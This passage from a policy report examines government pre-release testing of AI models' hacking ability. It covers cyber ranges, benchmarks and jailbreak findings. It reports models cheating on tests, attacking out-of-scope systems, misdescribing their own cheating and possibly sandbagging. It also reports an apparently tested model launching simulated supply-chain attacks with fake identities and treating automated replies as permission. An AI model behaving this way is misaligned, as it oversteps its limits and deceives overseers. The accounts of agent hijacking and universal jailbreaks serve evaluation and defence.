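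More of one kind of access cannot fully replace another. A backdoor may be very hard to find with black-box access even if testers have all the training data, and deeper access helps little if testers don't have time to use it. Deeper access also creates risks for the developer, since someone could use what the testers learn to copy the model's design or defeat its safeguards. Developers can reduce these risks by keeping the model on their own servers and giving testers controlled tools to examine it.

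The authors think developers can reach AL2 now. They found no case of outside evaluators using white-box access on a closed model. But they relied on public information as of January 2026, so they could have missed any access that intelligence agencies receive privately.

### Fitting the work into 30 days

The executive order's full 30-day window contains 20 to 22 weekdays, including any public holidays. That is just long enough for AL1 or AL2, and for the 20 business days that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats as appropriate in most cases. It leaves at most two extra days for the slower methods of AL3.

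A developer may offer much less than the full window. In one to three weeks, according to Charnock and colleagues, evaluators can often find only obvious vulnerabilities. They usually lack time to design new tests, adapt old ones or repeat those that failed. A model that shows little hacking ability in one week might show much more after a month of careful elicitation.

The length of the window also does not indicate how much access testers get. The order requires only that the framework allow developers to provide "access", and the framework is unpublished, so outsiders cannot tell whether government testers may fine-tune the models or only send them prompts.

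The NSA could save time by preparing its exercises and tools on models already available. It could also run many attempts at once if the developer supplied enough computing capacity. At UK AISI's average cost per attempt, 300 attempts at each of 100 exercises would cost about $300,000, which is not a large sum for a government programme.

Elicitation is harder to speed up, because testers have to work out what went wrong, change something and try again. They would do best to spend most of the testing window doing this on hard exercises that the model nearly solves. They would learn little about a strong model from days of easy exercises.

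### Successes that don't count

Models sometimes reach the answer in a way that the exercise was not meant to allow, so a success may not be genuine. UK AISI studied this in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*. In its hacking exercises, the model has to find a hidden string, or "flag", within set rules. Every model in the study sometimes broke the rules. Some searched the internet for solutions, attacked machines outside the exercise or probed the testing software to try to find the flag.

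The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports attempts by all five models tested, with a rate of 14.1% for GPT-5.4. Most of these attempts may not have affected the scores. UK AISI reviews transcripts by hand for its published evaluations and knows of no successful cheating that has inflated the results, but it cannot rule out cheating that nobody noticed. Asking the models did not solve this problem, because they described what they had done as wrong less than half the time.

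Hamin and Edelman, writing for CAISI in November 2025, reported false successes in at least 4.8% of the logs from one of its internal benchmarks. In those logs, the model passed by overloading the target server until it crashed, when the exercises were supposed to test whether the model could exploit a known vulnerability. Crashing a server this way can do real damage, but it requires a different and much simpler skill.

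In at least 0.3% of the logs from Cybench, a public set of 40 hacking exercises, the model succeeded by using answers it had found online. CAISI identified three cases for GPT-5 and one for o3. Even one false success can matter if officials are deciding whether a model can do something for the first time.

To counter cheating, testers have AI reviewers search the transcripts for known tricks, then check what the reviewers flag and close the loopholes. They can also cut off internet access where an exercise doesn't need it. These measures take time, and UK AISI worries that faster release schedules will pressure evaluators to skip them. UK AISI says cheating has already seriously affected METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol.

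Transcripts are less useful if a model memorised the solutions during training, which is one reason to keep the US benchmark secret. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing dangerous abilities, treats memorisation as a problem for any fixed set of questions. UK AISI and Irregular used private exercises in their work on computing budgets. NIST is also withholding test data from developers in an evaluation programme it launched in July 2026, although PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that the programme will initially test models that handle images and text.

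If the model runs on its developer's servers, the developer may be able to record every private exercise that the testers send. To keep the exercises private, the NSA would need either an agreement that the company will not keep or train on them, or a way to run the model on government-controlled machines. Replacing the exercises regularly would limit the damage from a leak.

### Models that recognise a test

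A model may behave differently when something in its instructions suggests a test. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that this can make results a poor guide to real use, where such signs are unlikely to appear. Some models state in their written reasoning that they might be in a test, but a model may also detect a test without mentioning it. Researchers do not yet have a settled way to measure this unstated detection.

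A model that recognizes it is being tested won't necessarily score lower on hacking. The greater concern for the NSA's threshold is that a model might underperform on purpose, which *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* also gives as one reason to treat scores as lower bounds. Deliberate underperformance would make a low score even weaker evidence of safety, but a genuine success would still prove that the model has the ability.

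Testers can make their exercises more realistic and report any signs that the model recognized the test alongside its score. They can also fine-tune the model to see whether it reveals abilities it had not shown, or examine its internal calculations for signs of underperformance. Researchers have had some success with these methods on open models, but using them on an unreleased commercial model requires the deeper access of AL2 or AL3. The depth of access under the US framework therefore matters as much as its length.

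### Changes after the test

A developer may keep training a model until shortly before release. Charnock and colleagues warn that even within 20 business days, a model can change so much that the version evaluators receive differs a good deal from the one the public gets. Testers could prepare their tools on an early version and repeat the important exercises on the final one.

The same model can also perform differently on different computers, because someone may have compressed it to save memory, set up the software wrongly or limited how much text it can handle at once. The International Network considers this a particular risk when evaluators run models themselves, as US agencies may have to do if they test in a classified setting. It recommends running a few exercises first and comparing the results with the developer's published scores, since a large discrepancy may mean the testers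 have a weakened copy.

Users can also get more out of a model after release, even if the developer doesn't change it. People build better tools for it and learn better ways to prompt it, and AISI points out that falling prices make large token budgets available to more users. A model that fell below the NSA's threshold in June could exceed it by December. Its safeguards may also weaken, because someone finds a way around them or the developer relaxes a filter that blocked too many legitimate requests.

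The obvious way to deal with these limits is to record the exact version, tools and settings, and to test again. CAISI's agreements provide for further assessment after release, but the executive order does not require the NSA to retest a model it has found to be below the threshold. It would be sensible for the NSA to do so whenever better tools or a large fall in cost might change the result.

### What a model can do and what it tends to do

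Even a perfect measurement of hacking ability would not show how a model behaves when nobody has asked it to hack. For example, two AI assistants at the hospital with the online appointment system could both be able to break into patients' records and have the same score on a hacking benchmark. If they lacked permission to open a file, one might stop and ask for help while the other broke in to finish its task.

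Testing what a model can do requires almost the opposite approach from testing what it tends to do, which much of the research calls "propensity". To measure ability, testers tell the model to attack and give it every reasonable advantage, often removing its safeguards. To measure propensity, they need to give an ordinary task to the version people will use and see whether it oversteps its permissions without encouragement.

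The rule-breaking in UK AISI's exercises is some evidence of how models tend to behave, because nobody had told them to cheat. But UK AISI had told them to hack, within limits, and a model might well be more careful in an ordinary office task. UK AISI found no clear relationship between a model's ability and how often it tried to cheat, and thinks the details of training have a large influence. If that is right, officials cannot infer from a rising hacking score that a model has become more inclined to break rules.

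The US benchmark measures only a model's ability. CAISI likewise treats a model's willingness to violate the spirit of its instructions as a separate question from whether a score is valid. A finding that a model is covered therefore indicates how much harm it could do in a computer system, but not how likely it is to act without instructions, as some agents did in tests during 2026.

A model's tendencies are also harder to test before release, because a model that recognises a test may behave well only during the test. Developers and agencies can reduce this uncertainty by monitoring the model in ordinary use, with suitable protection for users' privacy, and by limiting which systems it can reach until they have seen enough of its behaviour.

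## Controlled tests of models' hacking ability

A controlled test gives a model a target to attack, some tools and a limit on how long it can try. Software then checks whether the attack worked. UK AISI has described its exercises in the most detail, while CAISI's published evaluations mainly cover Chinese models that were already available.

### How testers build an exercise

The instructions usually name one target and one goal. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a typical set. The model has to break into a named machine and read a file that contains the flag. The instructions list the networks it may attack and put the scoring machine off limits. The model gets a virtual computer running Kali Linux, an operating system that comes with standard hacking tools, and tools to run commands and submit its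 answer.

The model writes a command, the testing software runs it and returns the output, and the model decides what to do next. In a long attack, the record of past commands becomes longer than the model can handle, so the software replaces it with a summary. Usually nobody supervises the test. If the model asks a question, it gets a standard reply telling it to use its best judgement.

Testers have to decide how isolated the target should be. In one AISI exercise described by OpenAI, agents had to break into three connected simulated networks. AISI gave them live internet access so they could download tools as a human attacker would. AISI later found that some agents had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. It provided no internet access for the hardest range it tested in 2026.

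AISI has typically given models up to 50 million tokens for its harder puzzles and 100 million for its cyber ranges, with five attempts at each puzzle and ten at each range. A full attempt at a range cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with the Chinese model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, according to The Decoder.

When a test has a flag, software scores it automatically by comparing two strings of text. In a range, testers also count how many steps of the attack the model completed. Neither score measures how easy the attack was to detect, so one that any security team would have noticed can score as well as a stealthy one.

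### Puzzles, real flaws and simulated networks

The simplest exercises are hacking puzzles called capture-the-flag challenges, which each test one or two skills. AISI has 95 such tasks at four levels of difficulty, covering subjects such as cryptography and web exploitation. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gives average pass rates on the expert tasks of 71.4% for GPT-5.5, 68.6% for Claude Mythos Preview and 52.4% for GPT-5.4. A difference of a few points means little here, because AISI's own report on Mythos Preview, a few weeks earlier, gave that model 73%.

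Puzzle results can also understate what models will soon be able to do. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, tested Chinese and American models at the Shanghai AI Laboratory on the public Cybench puzzles. The models quickly solved easy and medium tasks but failed those that needed long planning. They tended to succeed on the first try or not at all, because they could not identify their errors. The paper covers models available by the end of January 2026. By April, AISI had seen a model carry out a 32-step attack.

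Other exercises give the model a real, publicly known vulnerability and require it to write an exploit. ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, uses 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. It gives partial credit, with results ranging from crashing the program, to reading and changing its memory, to running code of the attacker's choosing.

Because the flaws are public, a model's training data may include the solutions. OpenAI worried about this when GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, so it built another test from 20 serious V8 flaws disclosed between June and August 2026. Astra still succeeded much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and used far fewer tokens. It also found two zero-days during the test and used them in an attack. A benchmark of known flaws can therefore lead to new discoveries if it runs on real, recent software, but testers cannot count on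 this.

Some tests require the model to find a new flaw. FrontierCyber, a benchmark described in Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, uses current software and hardware that anyone can buy. Testers set a goal they can verify the model has reached, such as gaining control of a device, without planting a vulnerability or working out a solution first. GPT-6 Astra did much better on easy, medium and hard challenges than the model Irregular compared it with, but neither solved any in the top "Elite" tier. Such failures are harder to interpret than failures on puzzles known to have a solution, because a well-made product may have no flaw that anyone could find in the time allowed.

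A cyber range tests whether a model can combine many skills in one long attack. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) explains that AISI first adapted public puzzles and later built its own ranges. The puzzles were too simple and unrealistic for advanced models, and they rarely simulated the monitoring an attacker would face.

A range is probably the best of these tests for predicting what an attacker could do to a company. FrontierCyber is more relevant to whether defenders could use the model to find flaws in their own software, because it is closer to that work. A single "cyber score" could hide a large difference between the two abilities.

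### From Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Kimi K2

The American and British institutes jointly tested two models before their release. They published a report on Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 19 November 2024 and one on OpenAI's o1 on 18 December.

The 2024 tests showed that two governments could examine a commercial model together before its release, but models at the time were still poor at hacking. AISI found that none could complete an expert-level task before April 2025. Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body* reports that models succeeded at about half of apprentice-level tasks by December 2025, compared with under 10% two years earlier.

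CAISI later evaluated the Chinese model DeepSeek V3.1 and then Kimi K2 Thinking, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI released on 6 November 2025. CAISI tested Kimi on hacking, software engineering, science and mathematics, and judged it the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release, but still behind the leading American ones. In hacking, Kimi was only modestly better than DeepSeek V3.1.

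These evaluations came after release, so they mainly helped officials understand how far China had got.

### The Last Ones

AISI's best-known range, "The Last Ones", simulates a company network with about 20 machines in four sections. The attack has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it.

Models improved quickly at a simulated attack on a company before any of them completed it. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) cites figures that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published in March 2026. Over 18 months, the best public models had gone from almost no progress to completing more than half of the attack, though none had finished it. Each full attempt cost about £65.

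The following month, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to solve The Last Ones in full. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported results for a newer checkpoint, or saved version, of Mythos Preview. It solved The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. It also solved Cooling Tower, the industrial control system range that the earlier version had failed to solve, in 3 of 10. GPT-5.5 solved The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, one more than AISI had first reported.

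Ten attempts are enough to prove that a model can do something, but they give only a rough idea of how often it succeeds. If a model succeeds three times in ten, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate is roughly 7% to 65%. The interval excludes rates that would make this result surprising. A model with a true rate of 6.7% would succeed three or more times in ten only about 2.5% of the time, and a model with a true rate of 65% would succeed three times or fewer about 2.5% of the time.

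The same calculation gives these intervals for the other results:

| Model | Complete solutions of The Last Ones | 95% interval for the true success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 0% to 31% |
| GPT-5.5, in May | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| Mythos Preview, later checkpoint | 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |

The apparent doubling in successes between the two versions of Mythos Preview could easily be luck. If the versions were equally good and had nine successes in 20 attempts between them, chance would produce a gap of at least three about 37% of the time. The Cooling Tower results are a further reason to think the newer version really was better.

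This uncertainty matters less to an attacker who can keep trying unnoticed. At $85 per attempt, each success would cost about $1,200 on average at a 7% success rate, and about $130 at 65%.

Small improvements on each step can also produce large changes in how often a model completes all 32. Suppose, for simplicity, that a model has the same chance of getting through each step and cannot retry. It would need a success rate of about 96.3% per step to finish 30% of the time, and about 98.4% to finish 60% of the time. Real steps vary in difficulty and models do retry, but this sensitivity is one reason to look at average progress as well as complete solutions.

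### Doubling times

AISI also tracks growth in the length of tasks that models complete with an 80% success rate, measuring length by the time a skilled person would need. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 16 minutes on AISI's puzzle suite. AISI fits an exponential curve to the best models' results over time.

In November 2025 it estimated that the achievable length doubled every 8 months. In February 2026 it shortened this estimate to 4.7 months, measured from late 2024, which raised the implied yearly growth from about 2.8 times to nearly 6 times.

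Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat both trends. Going from 16 minutes to eight hours requires about five doublings, or nearly two years at the faster rate. Sonnet 4.5 came out in autumn 2025, and by the following May, Mythos Preview was solving all six of the suite's tasks of eight hours or more every time, even though AISI limited it to 2.5 million tokens. AISI did not know whether the two models were an exception or the start of a faster trend.

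Those six tasks are the weakest part of the estimate, because a different six might have been easier or harder for models. AISI timed human experts on only just over a third of the whole suite and relied on experts' guesses of how long the rest would take. Few of the timings were for the longest tasks.

However, the trend does not depend on any one model. When AISI left out each of the earlier models in turn, the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. AISI also calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's separate tests of software engineering. Both sets of tasks are self-contained and easy to score, so they could share the same bias, but it seems safe to conclude that the ability was doubling within months. The exact figure, though, is a poor basis for predicting when a model will pass a particular threshold.

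### What the ranges leave out

AISI acknowledged that its early ranges were easier to attack than real networks because they "lack security features that are often present, such as active defenders and defensive tooling". Models also faced no penalty for actions that would have set off an alarm. AISI therefore could not say for sure whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system.

The designers also built a route through The Last Ones, which a model may eventually find if it tries enough possibilities. An attacker who breaks into a real company has no guarantee that such a route exists.

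AISI spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, to address some of this. It worked with the security company SpecterOps, and the NCSC helped review the design. The range imitates a company that does sensitive research, with three separate Windows domains, a dedicated machine for administrators, encrypted or signed internal traffic and automated protection on individual machines. The goal was to gain administrative control of the research domain, and nobody planted a route to it.

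AISI announced the first results on 1 December 2026. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 that it completed, and GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, according to Mathur in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. These results are much less ambiguous than 3 out of 10, since the 95% interval for 12 successes in 12 starts at about 74%.

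Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The models formed hypotheses about how the services worked, designed experiments to test them and repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen models do this in its earlier ranges. Less than a year earlier, the models tested in Shanghai had generally been unable to recover from their own errors.

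But a misconfigured router in Zero Energy let the models reach protected internal services from the start, although they had no login credentials, so they did not have to break in from outside, which might have been the hardest part. AISI had also turned off some of Windows' protection for stored credentials because it worked poorly with how the range ran its virtual machines.

The range still had no human or AI defenders. Its machines lacked patches from September 2026 onwards, and it had no cloud services, real users or neglected old systems. Not all of these differences make the test easier, because a real network usually has more places to get in. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, said the simulated network may be more secure than those of many companies. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*,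 he also warned that the results are no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team.

Results from the two ranges are good evidence that a strong model without safeguards can attack a company's network on its own if it is already inside and nobody is responding. There has been little public testing of whether it can do so while people are trying to stop it. That is a serious gap, because the NCSC found in March that models' attacks tended to be noisy and fairly easy to detect.

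Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had expected no model released in 2026 to solve Zero Energy. The American agencies face the same problem of tests becoming too easy. They had only 60 days to create their benchmark, so they probably had to rely heavily on existing exercises, and they will need to replace some of them often.

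### A simulated supply chain

In another test, prompted by real incidents, AISI examined whether models would attack systems that nobody had told them to attack. AISI ran the test on GPT-6 Astra before the model's public release, with the classifiers that normally block cyber attacks turned off.

The danger was a supply-chain attack, in which an attacker puts malicious code into software the target relies on, and the target unknowingly installs it. This can also harm many other users of that software. Attackers often go through open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to.

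Souly and colleagues used a language model to write 100 scenarios. In each, the tested model was in the middle of a difficult hacking exercise, its earlier attempts had failed, and someone appeared to have left internet access on by accident. Another model, usually Claude Opus 5, simulated the whole environment, including the output of every command and the people the tested model contacted, so no real project was at risk.

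The team ran each scenario five times. It took a closer look at the ten that had most often provoked attacks in early testing, and used the other 90 to measure behaviour more broadly. Other models scored the transcripts against detailed criteria, and people checked the scores.

GPT-6 Astra tried to deliver malicious code to an outside project in 29.2% of runs, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). The rate was 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5, which AISI tested on fewer scenarios. Some of Astra's attempts involved fake identities, and comments from fake accounts that disputed accurate security reviews.

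The original instructions listed the permitted networks without mentioning the internet, so the rules were arguably unclear. To test this, the team added a sentence stating that anything not listed was out of scope. With this explicit rule in place, the number of complete attacks by Astra in the ten most provocative scenarios fell from 26 in 50 runs to 4 in 49.

In the same ten scenarios, Astra asked for permission at least once in 82% of runs. It always received the standard automated reply about using its best judgement, and in 44% of runs it treated this as approval, sometimes after noting in its reasoning that the message was probably automated. This set-up is a poor way to supervise a model that asks before it acts, because every question gets a reply encouraging the model to continue.

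The main weakness of the experiment is that Astra may have recognised that the environment was fake. It often considered the possibility, and sometimes gave it as a reason to attack. It did so more often than the older models, which may explain part of the difference between them. In one run, though, it miscounted a 64-character string as 63 characters and took this as evidence of a simulation. It also attacked some targets that it had earlier described as probably real.

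AISI designed the scenarios to provoke the behaviour and turned off the safeguards meant to stop it, so the 29.2% rate does not show how often Astra would do this in ordinary use. But some runs ended while Astra was still struggling to create an account, so a longer limit might have produced more attacks. The safer conclusion is that the behaviour was common enough under these conditions for OpenAI to need strong outside controls, whatever the reason for it. The NSA's benchmark would not detect this behaviour because it measures ability.

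### Kimi K3 and models that nobody offers early

Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 to the public on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. The company has no known agreement to give CAISI early access, and the American and British evaluators published their results on 23 July, a week after the release.

The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found Kimi K3 well behind the best American models but ahead of GLM-5.2, previously the most capable open model for hacking. Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, but all of its credit came from partial progress. It did not achieve full code execution on any of the 41 tasks, while the strongest models did so on an average of 20.

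In The Last Ones, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. But it completed the whole attack in 1 of 10 attempts. The best American models had by then succeeded in 6 and 7 of 10. The 95% interval for Kimi K3's success rate runs from about 0.3% to 45%, so the evaluators learned that it could succeed but very little about how often it would.

The evaluators also placed Kimi K3 on a general scale of hacking ability, where its position was even less certain. The scale draws on item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates a student's ability from the difficulty of the questions they answer correctly. A gain of 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. A model with a 50% chance (odds of one to one) would rise to about 91% (ten to one), and one with a 5% chance would rise to about 34%.

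Evaluators need results from many different tasks to place a model on the scale accurately. They had only ExploitBench results for Kimi K3, so they gave it a wider margin of error than the other models. ExploitBench covers only exploit development in one piece of software. A model could be unusually weak at attacking browsers but much better at attacking company networks, and Kimi K3's success on the range roughly fits that pattern.

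The evaluators said that the way Moonshot hosted the model had limited which tests they could run, but they did not explain why. One plausible reason is that testing a model on someone else's servers could expose the testers' private exercises. AISI planned to repeat its usual tests once it could get the weights. Moonshot later released them under a custom licence, according to TechInformed.

The comparison favours the American models in one respect. The evaluators disabled the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, whereas Kimi K3's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting attacks. As Woodward and Rogoyski point out, the American models tested were therefore not the products customers use. An ordinary attacker choosing between those products and Kimi K3 would find a smaller gap in ability.

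The early-access scheme cannot do much about a model like this, because its foreign developer has little reason to give the NSA a copy before release. The American framework also reportedly excludes open models.

Early access to American models may still help indirectly. In July, AISI found that the leading open models were about as good at hacking as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier, compared with a gap of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. Testing a strong American model therefore gives some idea of what anyone will be able to download a few months later, and defenders can use that time to find and patch flaws. They may have less time than AISI estimated, since it did not tune its set-up for the open models and may have underestimated them. Kimi K3 first solved The Last Ones a little over three months after Mythos Preview was announced, though it was far less reliable.

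### Turning a score into a threshold

The simplest threshold would be a minimum score on a fixed test, but the choice of test can matter as much as the minimum score. If the NSA had required one complete solution of The Last Ones, Mythos Preview would have been the only known model to pass in April 2026. By late July, four released closed models and Kimi K3 had passed. If the NSA had instead required full code execution on a quarter of ExploitBench, Kimi K3 would have fallen far short.

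Officials also need a rule for handling uncertainty in test results. Suppose they decide to cover any model that can solve a range at least half the time, and they test each model ten times. A cautious official might cover every model whose 95% interval includes 50%. Two successes would be enough, because the interval for 2 in 10 extends to about 56%. An official worried about burdening developers might cover only models whose whole interval lies above 50%, which would take nine successes.

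More attempts would reduce the disagreement. If a model succeeded in 30 of 100 attempts, the interval would be about 21% to 40%, and both officials would leave the model uncovered. At $85 per attempt, this would cost $8,500, which is little for a government, but long attempts take time unless the testers can run many at once.

A threshold can also describe an ability in words, as OpenAI's does. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) places a model at the "Critical" level if, when suitably equipped, it can find zero-days and develop exploits for them on its own in "many well-protected systems". No single score settles whether a model meets that description. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that, based on test results and expert assessments, the company could not rule out the Critical level for Astra. By the model's release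 in September, OpenAI had decided that Astra met it.

A description like this stays meaningful when a benchmark becomes too easy, but it leaves a lot of room for judgement. In a borderline case, the result could depend on how OpenAI interprets "many" or "well-protected". Outsiders can at least read the definition and argue that the company has applied it wrongly.

Outsiders can't check decisions based on the NSA's threshold. They would need to know the exercises, the token limit, the number of attempts, the state of the safeguards, the cut-off and the rule for uncertainty, all of which belong to a classified process. A leaked score would be almost meaningless without these details.

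Public tests allow a rough check on the NSA's decisions in the clearest cases. If the NSA were known to have left out GPT-6 Astra, anyone could cite the model's results on Zero Energy and OpenAI's own Critical rating as evidence against that decision. Mistakes are most likely for models close to the threshold, but AISI's results would be too imprecise to show whether the NSA was right about them.

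## Real vulnerabilities found with early access

The best-documented flaws that government testers have found were in AI products. In 2025 CAISI found a way to take over OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, and both CAISI and UK AISI repeatedly got past the safeguards on commercial models. Developers reported the largest counts of flaws in ordinary software and made the discoveries about cryptography that US agencies acknowledged in December 2026.

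It matters who found each flaw, because Executive Order 14409 is based on the assumption that the government and trusted partners will do something useful with a model that its developer would not have done alone. If developers would find and report most of the flaws anyway, early access adds less than it seems to.

### Taking over ChatGPT Agent

ChatGPT Agent, which OpenAI released in July 2025, carries out tasks on a user's behalf. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), it can operate a web browser, run code in a terminal with limited network access, and use data from connected accounts such as Google Drive. Anyone who takes control of the agent can misuse any access the user has given it.

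CAISI found two previously unknown vulnerabilities in the product, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). Under certain circumstances, a sophisticated attacker could have remotely controlled the computer systems the agent could reach during a session and impersonated the user on other websites they had logged in to. OpenAI did not publish a severity rating, but most security teams would call the vulnerabilities serious.

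At first CAISI thought the two vulnerabilities were useless to an attacker because of other protections in the product. It then combined them with agent hijacking, and the full attack worked about half the time.

In agent hijacking, an attacker plants instructions in something an AI agent will read, as the stranger did in the email to the hospital assistant. The agent receives both its user's instructions and the material it reads as text, and may follow either. Hijacking alone gives the attacker only what the agent has permission to do, and a conventional software flaw may be impossible to reach from outside. Together they can do much more harm, because the hijacked agent may be able to reach the flaw, and exploiting the flaw may give the attacker access the agent doesn't have. Testers who knew only AI might never have found the two vulnerabilities, and those who knew only conventional security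 might have dismissed them as harmless.

A 50% success rate would not have protected users much, since an attacker could target several people. The main protection was that few attackers could have put the attack together.

CAISI reported the attack immediately and OpenAI fixed it within one business day. OpenAI could move this fast partly because it runs the service itself and did not have to wait for customers to install an update, as the maker of the hospital's appointment program would have to.

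Early access helped only indirectly. CAISI used its access before release to learn how the product fitted together, but attacked it after release, so the flaws were in a product that people were already using. An outside researcher with an ordinary account could in principle have found them too, but would probably have taken longer without CAISI's preparation.

CAISI also used ChatGPT Agent itself to help find the flaws. This is a small, early example of government testers using a model to discover vulnerabilities as well as measuring what it can do, which is what the executive order is meant to bring about.

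### Getting past the safeguards

UK AISI began attacking OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in May 2025 and continued through the releases of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. It mainly looked for universal jailbreaks, which are single techniques that get a model to answer many kinds of forbidden requests. The safeguards against hacking also depend on similar filters and monitoring.

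UK AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Some described configuration flaws that let harmful material into or out of the product without triggering moderation. OpenAI responded with product fixes, changes to how it enforced its policies, and further training for its classifiers. The two teams met about once a week. UK AISI would attack a prototype, wait for OpenAI to strengthen it, and attack again.

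In this case the access clearly helped the testers find vulnerabilities. OpenAI gave them unreleased prototypes of its safeguards, versions of the model with some guardrails removed, and its internal policy guidance. It also let them read the written reasoning of the models that monitor conversations, and turned off the system that bans suspicious accounts so they could keep trying.

But the same access makes it harder to judge how serious the flaws were. A real attacker would have had none of these advantages, and OpenAI acknowledged that some of the failures would have been much harder to find without them. By the end of the work, a universal attack required sophisticated techniques and set off many warnings while the testers were developing it. An ordinary user would probably have lost their account before finishing one. The dozen or so reports therefore should not be counted as a dozen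 ways the public could have misused the product.

Other groups were testing ChatGPT Agent at the same time as the government, so some of what government testers found might have turned up without them. VentureBeat, a technology news site, reported that 16 researchers with relevant doctorates submitted 110 attacks for OpenAI, 16 of which exceeded the company's internal risk thresholds. It also reported that testers found seven universal exploits and that OpenAI had fixes in place before launch.

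CAISI and UK AISI tested Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, filters that detect and block jailbreaks, on models such as Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) lists several weaknesses. Some planted text could make the filters miss a harmful exchange. Other attacks disguised a request or its answer, or split the harmful part into pieces that looked innocent. The testers also built software that improved a weak jailbreak step by step until it worked universally.

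Anthropic patched the flaws that involved planted text. It restructured its safeguards in response to one universal jailbreak, because it decided that blocking only that attack would leave similar ones open. This is probably the most valuable result in either company's account, since a patch for one jailbreak may stop working once someone rewords the attack.

With the testers' help, Anthropic found some of these weaknesses before it deployed the models and others afterwards, but it did not say which. It also did not say how many there were in total or how long the repairs took, so readers cannot tell how much of the benefit came before release.

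Both companies published these accounts on 12 September 2025. Later that month, NIST confirmed that CAISI's work had led to "concrete security improvements", but referred readers to the companies' posts for the details. The AI Security Institute's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* also referred readers to the posts. The basic facts seem reliable, since the companies were admitting flaws in their own products and the agencies endorsed what they wrote. But the companies chose which cases to describe, and they had less reason to pick a flaw that took months to fix than one that took a day.

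Both also concluded that testers find more through long collaborations than through single evaluations. Anthropic was in daily contact with the testers during critical phases and thought sustained work had uncovered more complex flaws. This is a reason to doubt that a single window of up to 30 days, spent mostly on a benchmark, would produce similar results.

### Anthropic's count of 6,202

The search for vulnerabilities moved to other people's software with Claude Mythos Preview, the model that prompted the executive order. Anthropic judged the model too dangerous for public release and at first gave it to a few large technology and Wall Street companies. On 2 June 2026, the day President Trump signed the order, Anthropic announced that 150 more organisations would get access.

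About two months after Anthropic announced the model, it had found 6,202 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity in open-source software, according to the company's own figure, reported in Insurance Journal's *Trump Takes Hands-Off Approach to AI Cybersecurity in New Order* (2026).

The article does not state how many of these findings a person had confirmed, how many already had patches, or whether Anthropic's staff or its partners ran the searches. The 6,202 findings could therefore be proven flaws or only suspected ones. The figure is good evidence that the model produced far more reports than a human team could have, but much weaker evidence of how many dangerous flaws have been fixed.

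The number could also understate what the model found. It covers only open-source software, but a bank with access to Mythos Preview would presumably search its private systems too, and would have little reason to publish the results. The count also excludes low- and medium-severity flaws, which attackers sometimes combine.

Anthropic chose to hold the model back and give it to selected organisations first, nearly two months before the order proposed such an arrangement, so government early access does not explain this result. The company carried out much of the process set out in the order by itself. The government was one of the parties asking to join, and administration officials had wanted more access for federal agencies so that the agencies could test their own networks.

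OpenAI also looks for flaws in other companies' products, and its *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) sets out how it will report those it finds in open-source and commercial software, including through analysis by AI agents. GPT-6 Astra found two zero-days in Chrome's V8. That is far fewer than the 6,202, but the model used both in an attack during the test, so there is much less doubt that they were real. In this case too, the developer did the testing.

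### From a scan to a confirmed flaw

A model that scans code produces candidates, and each of them needs several checks before anyone can safely call it a vulnerability. For the hospital's appointment program, the work might go like this:

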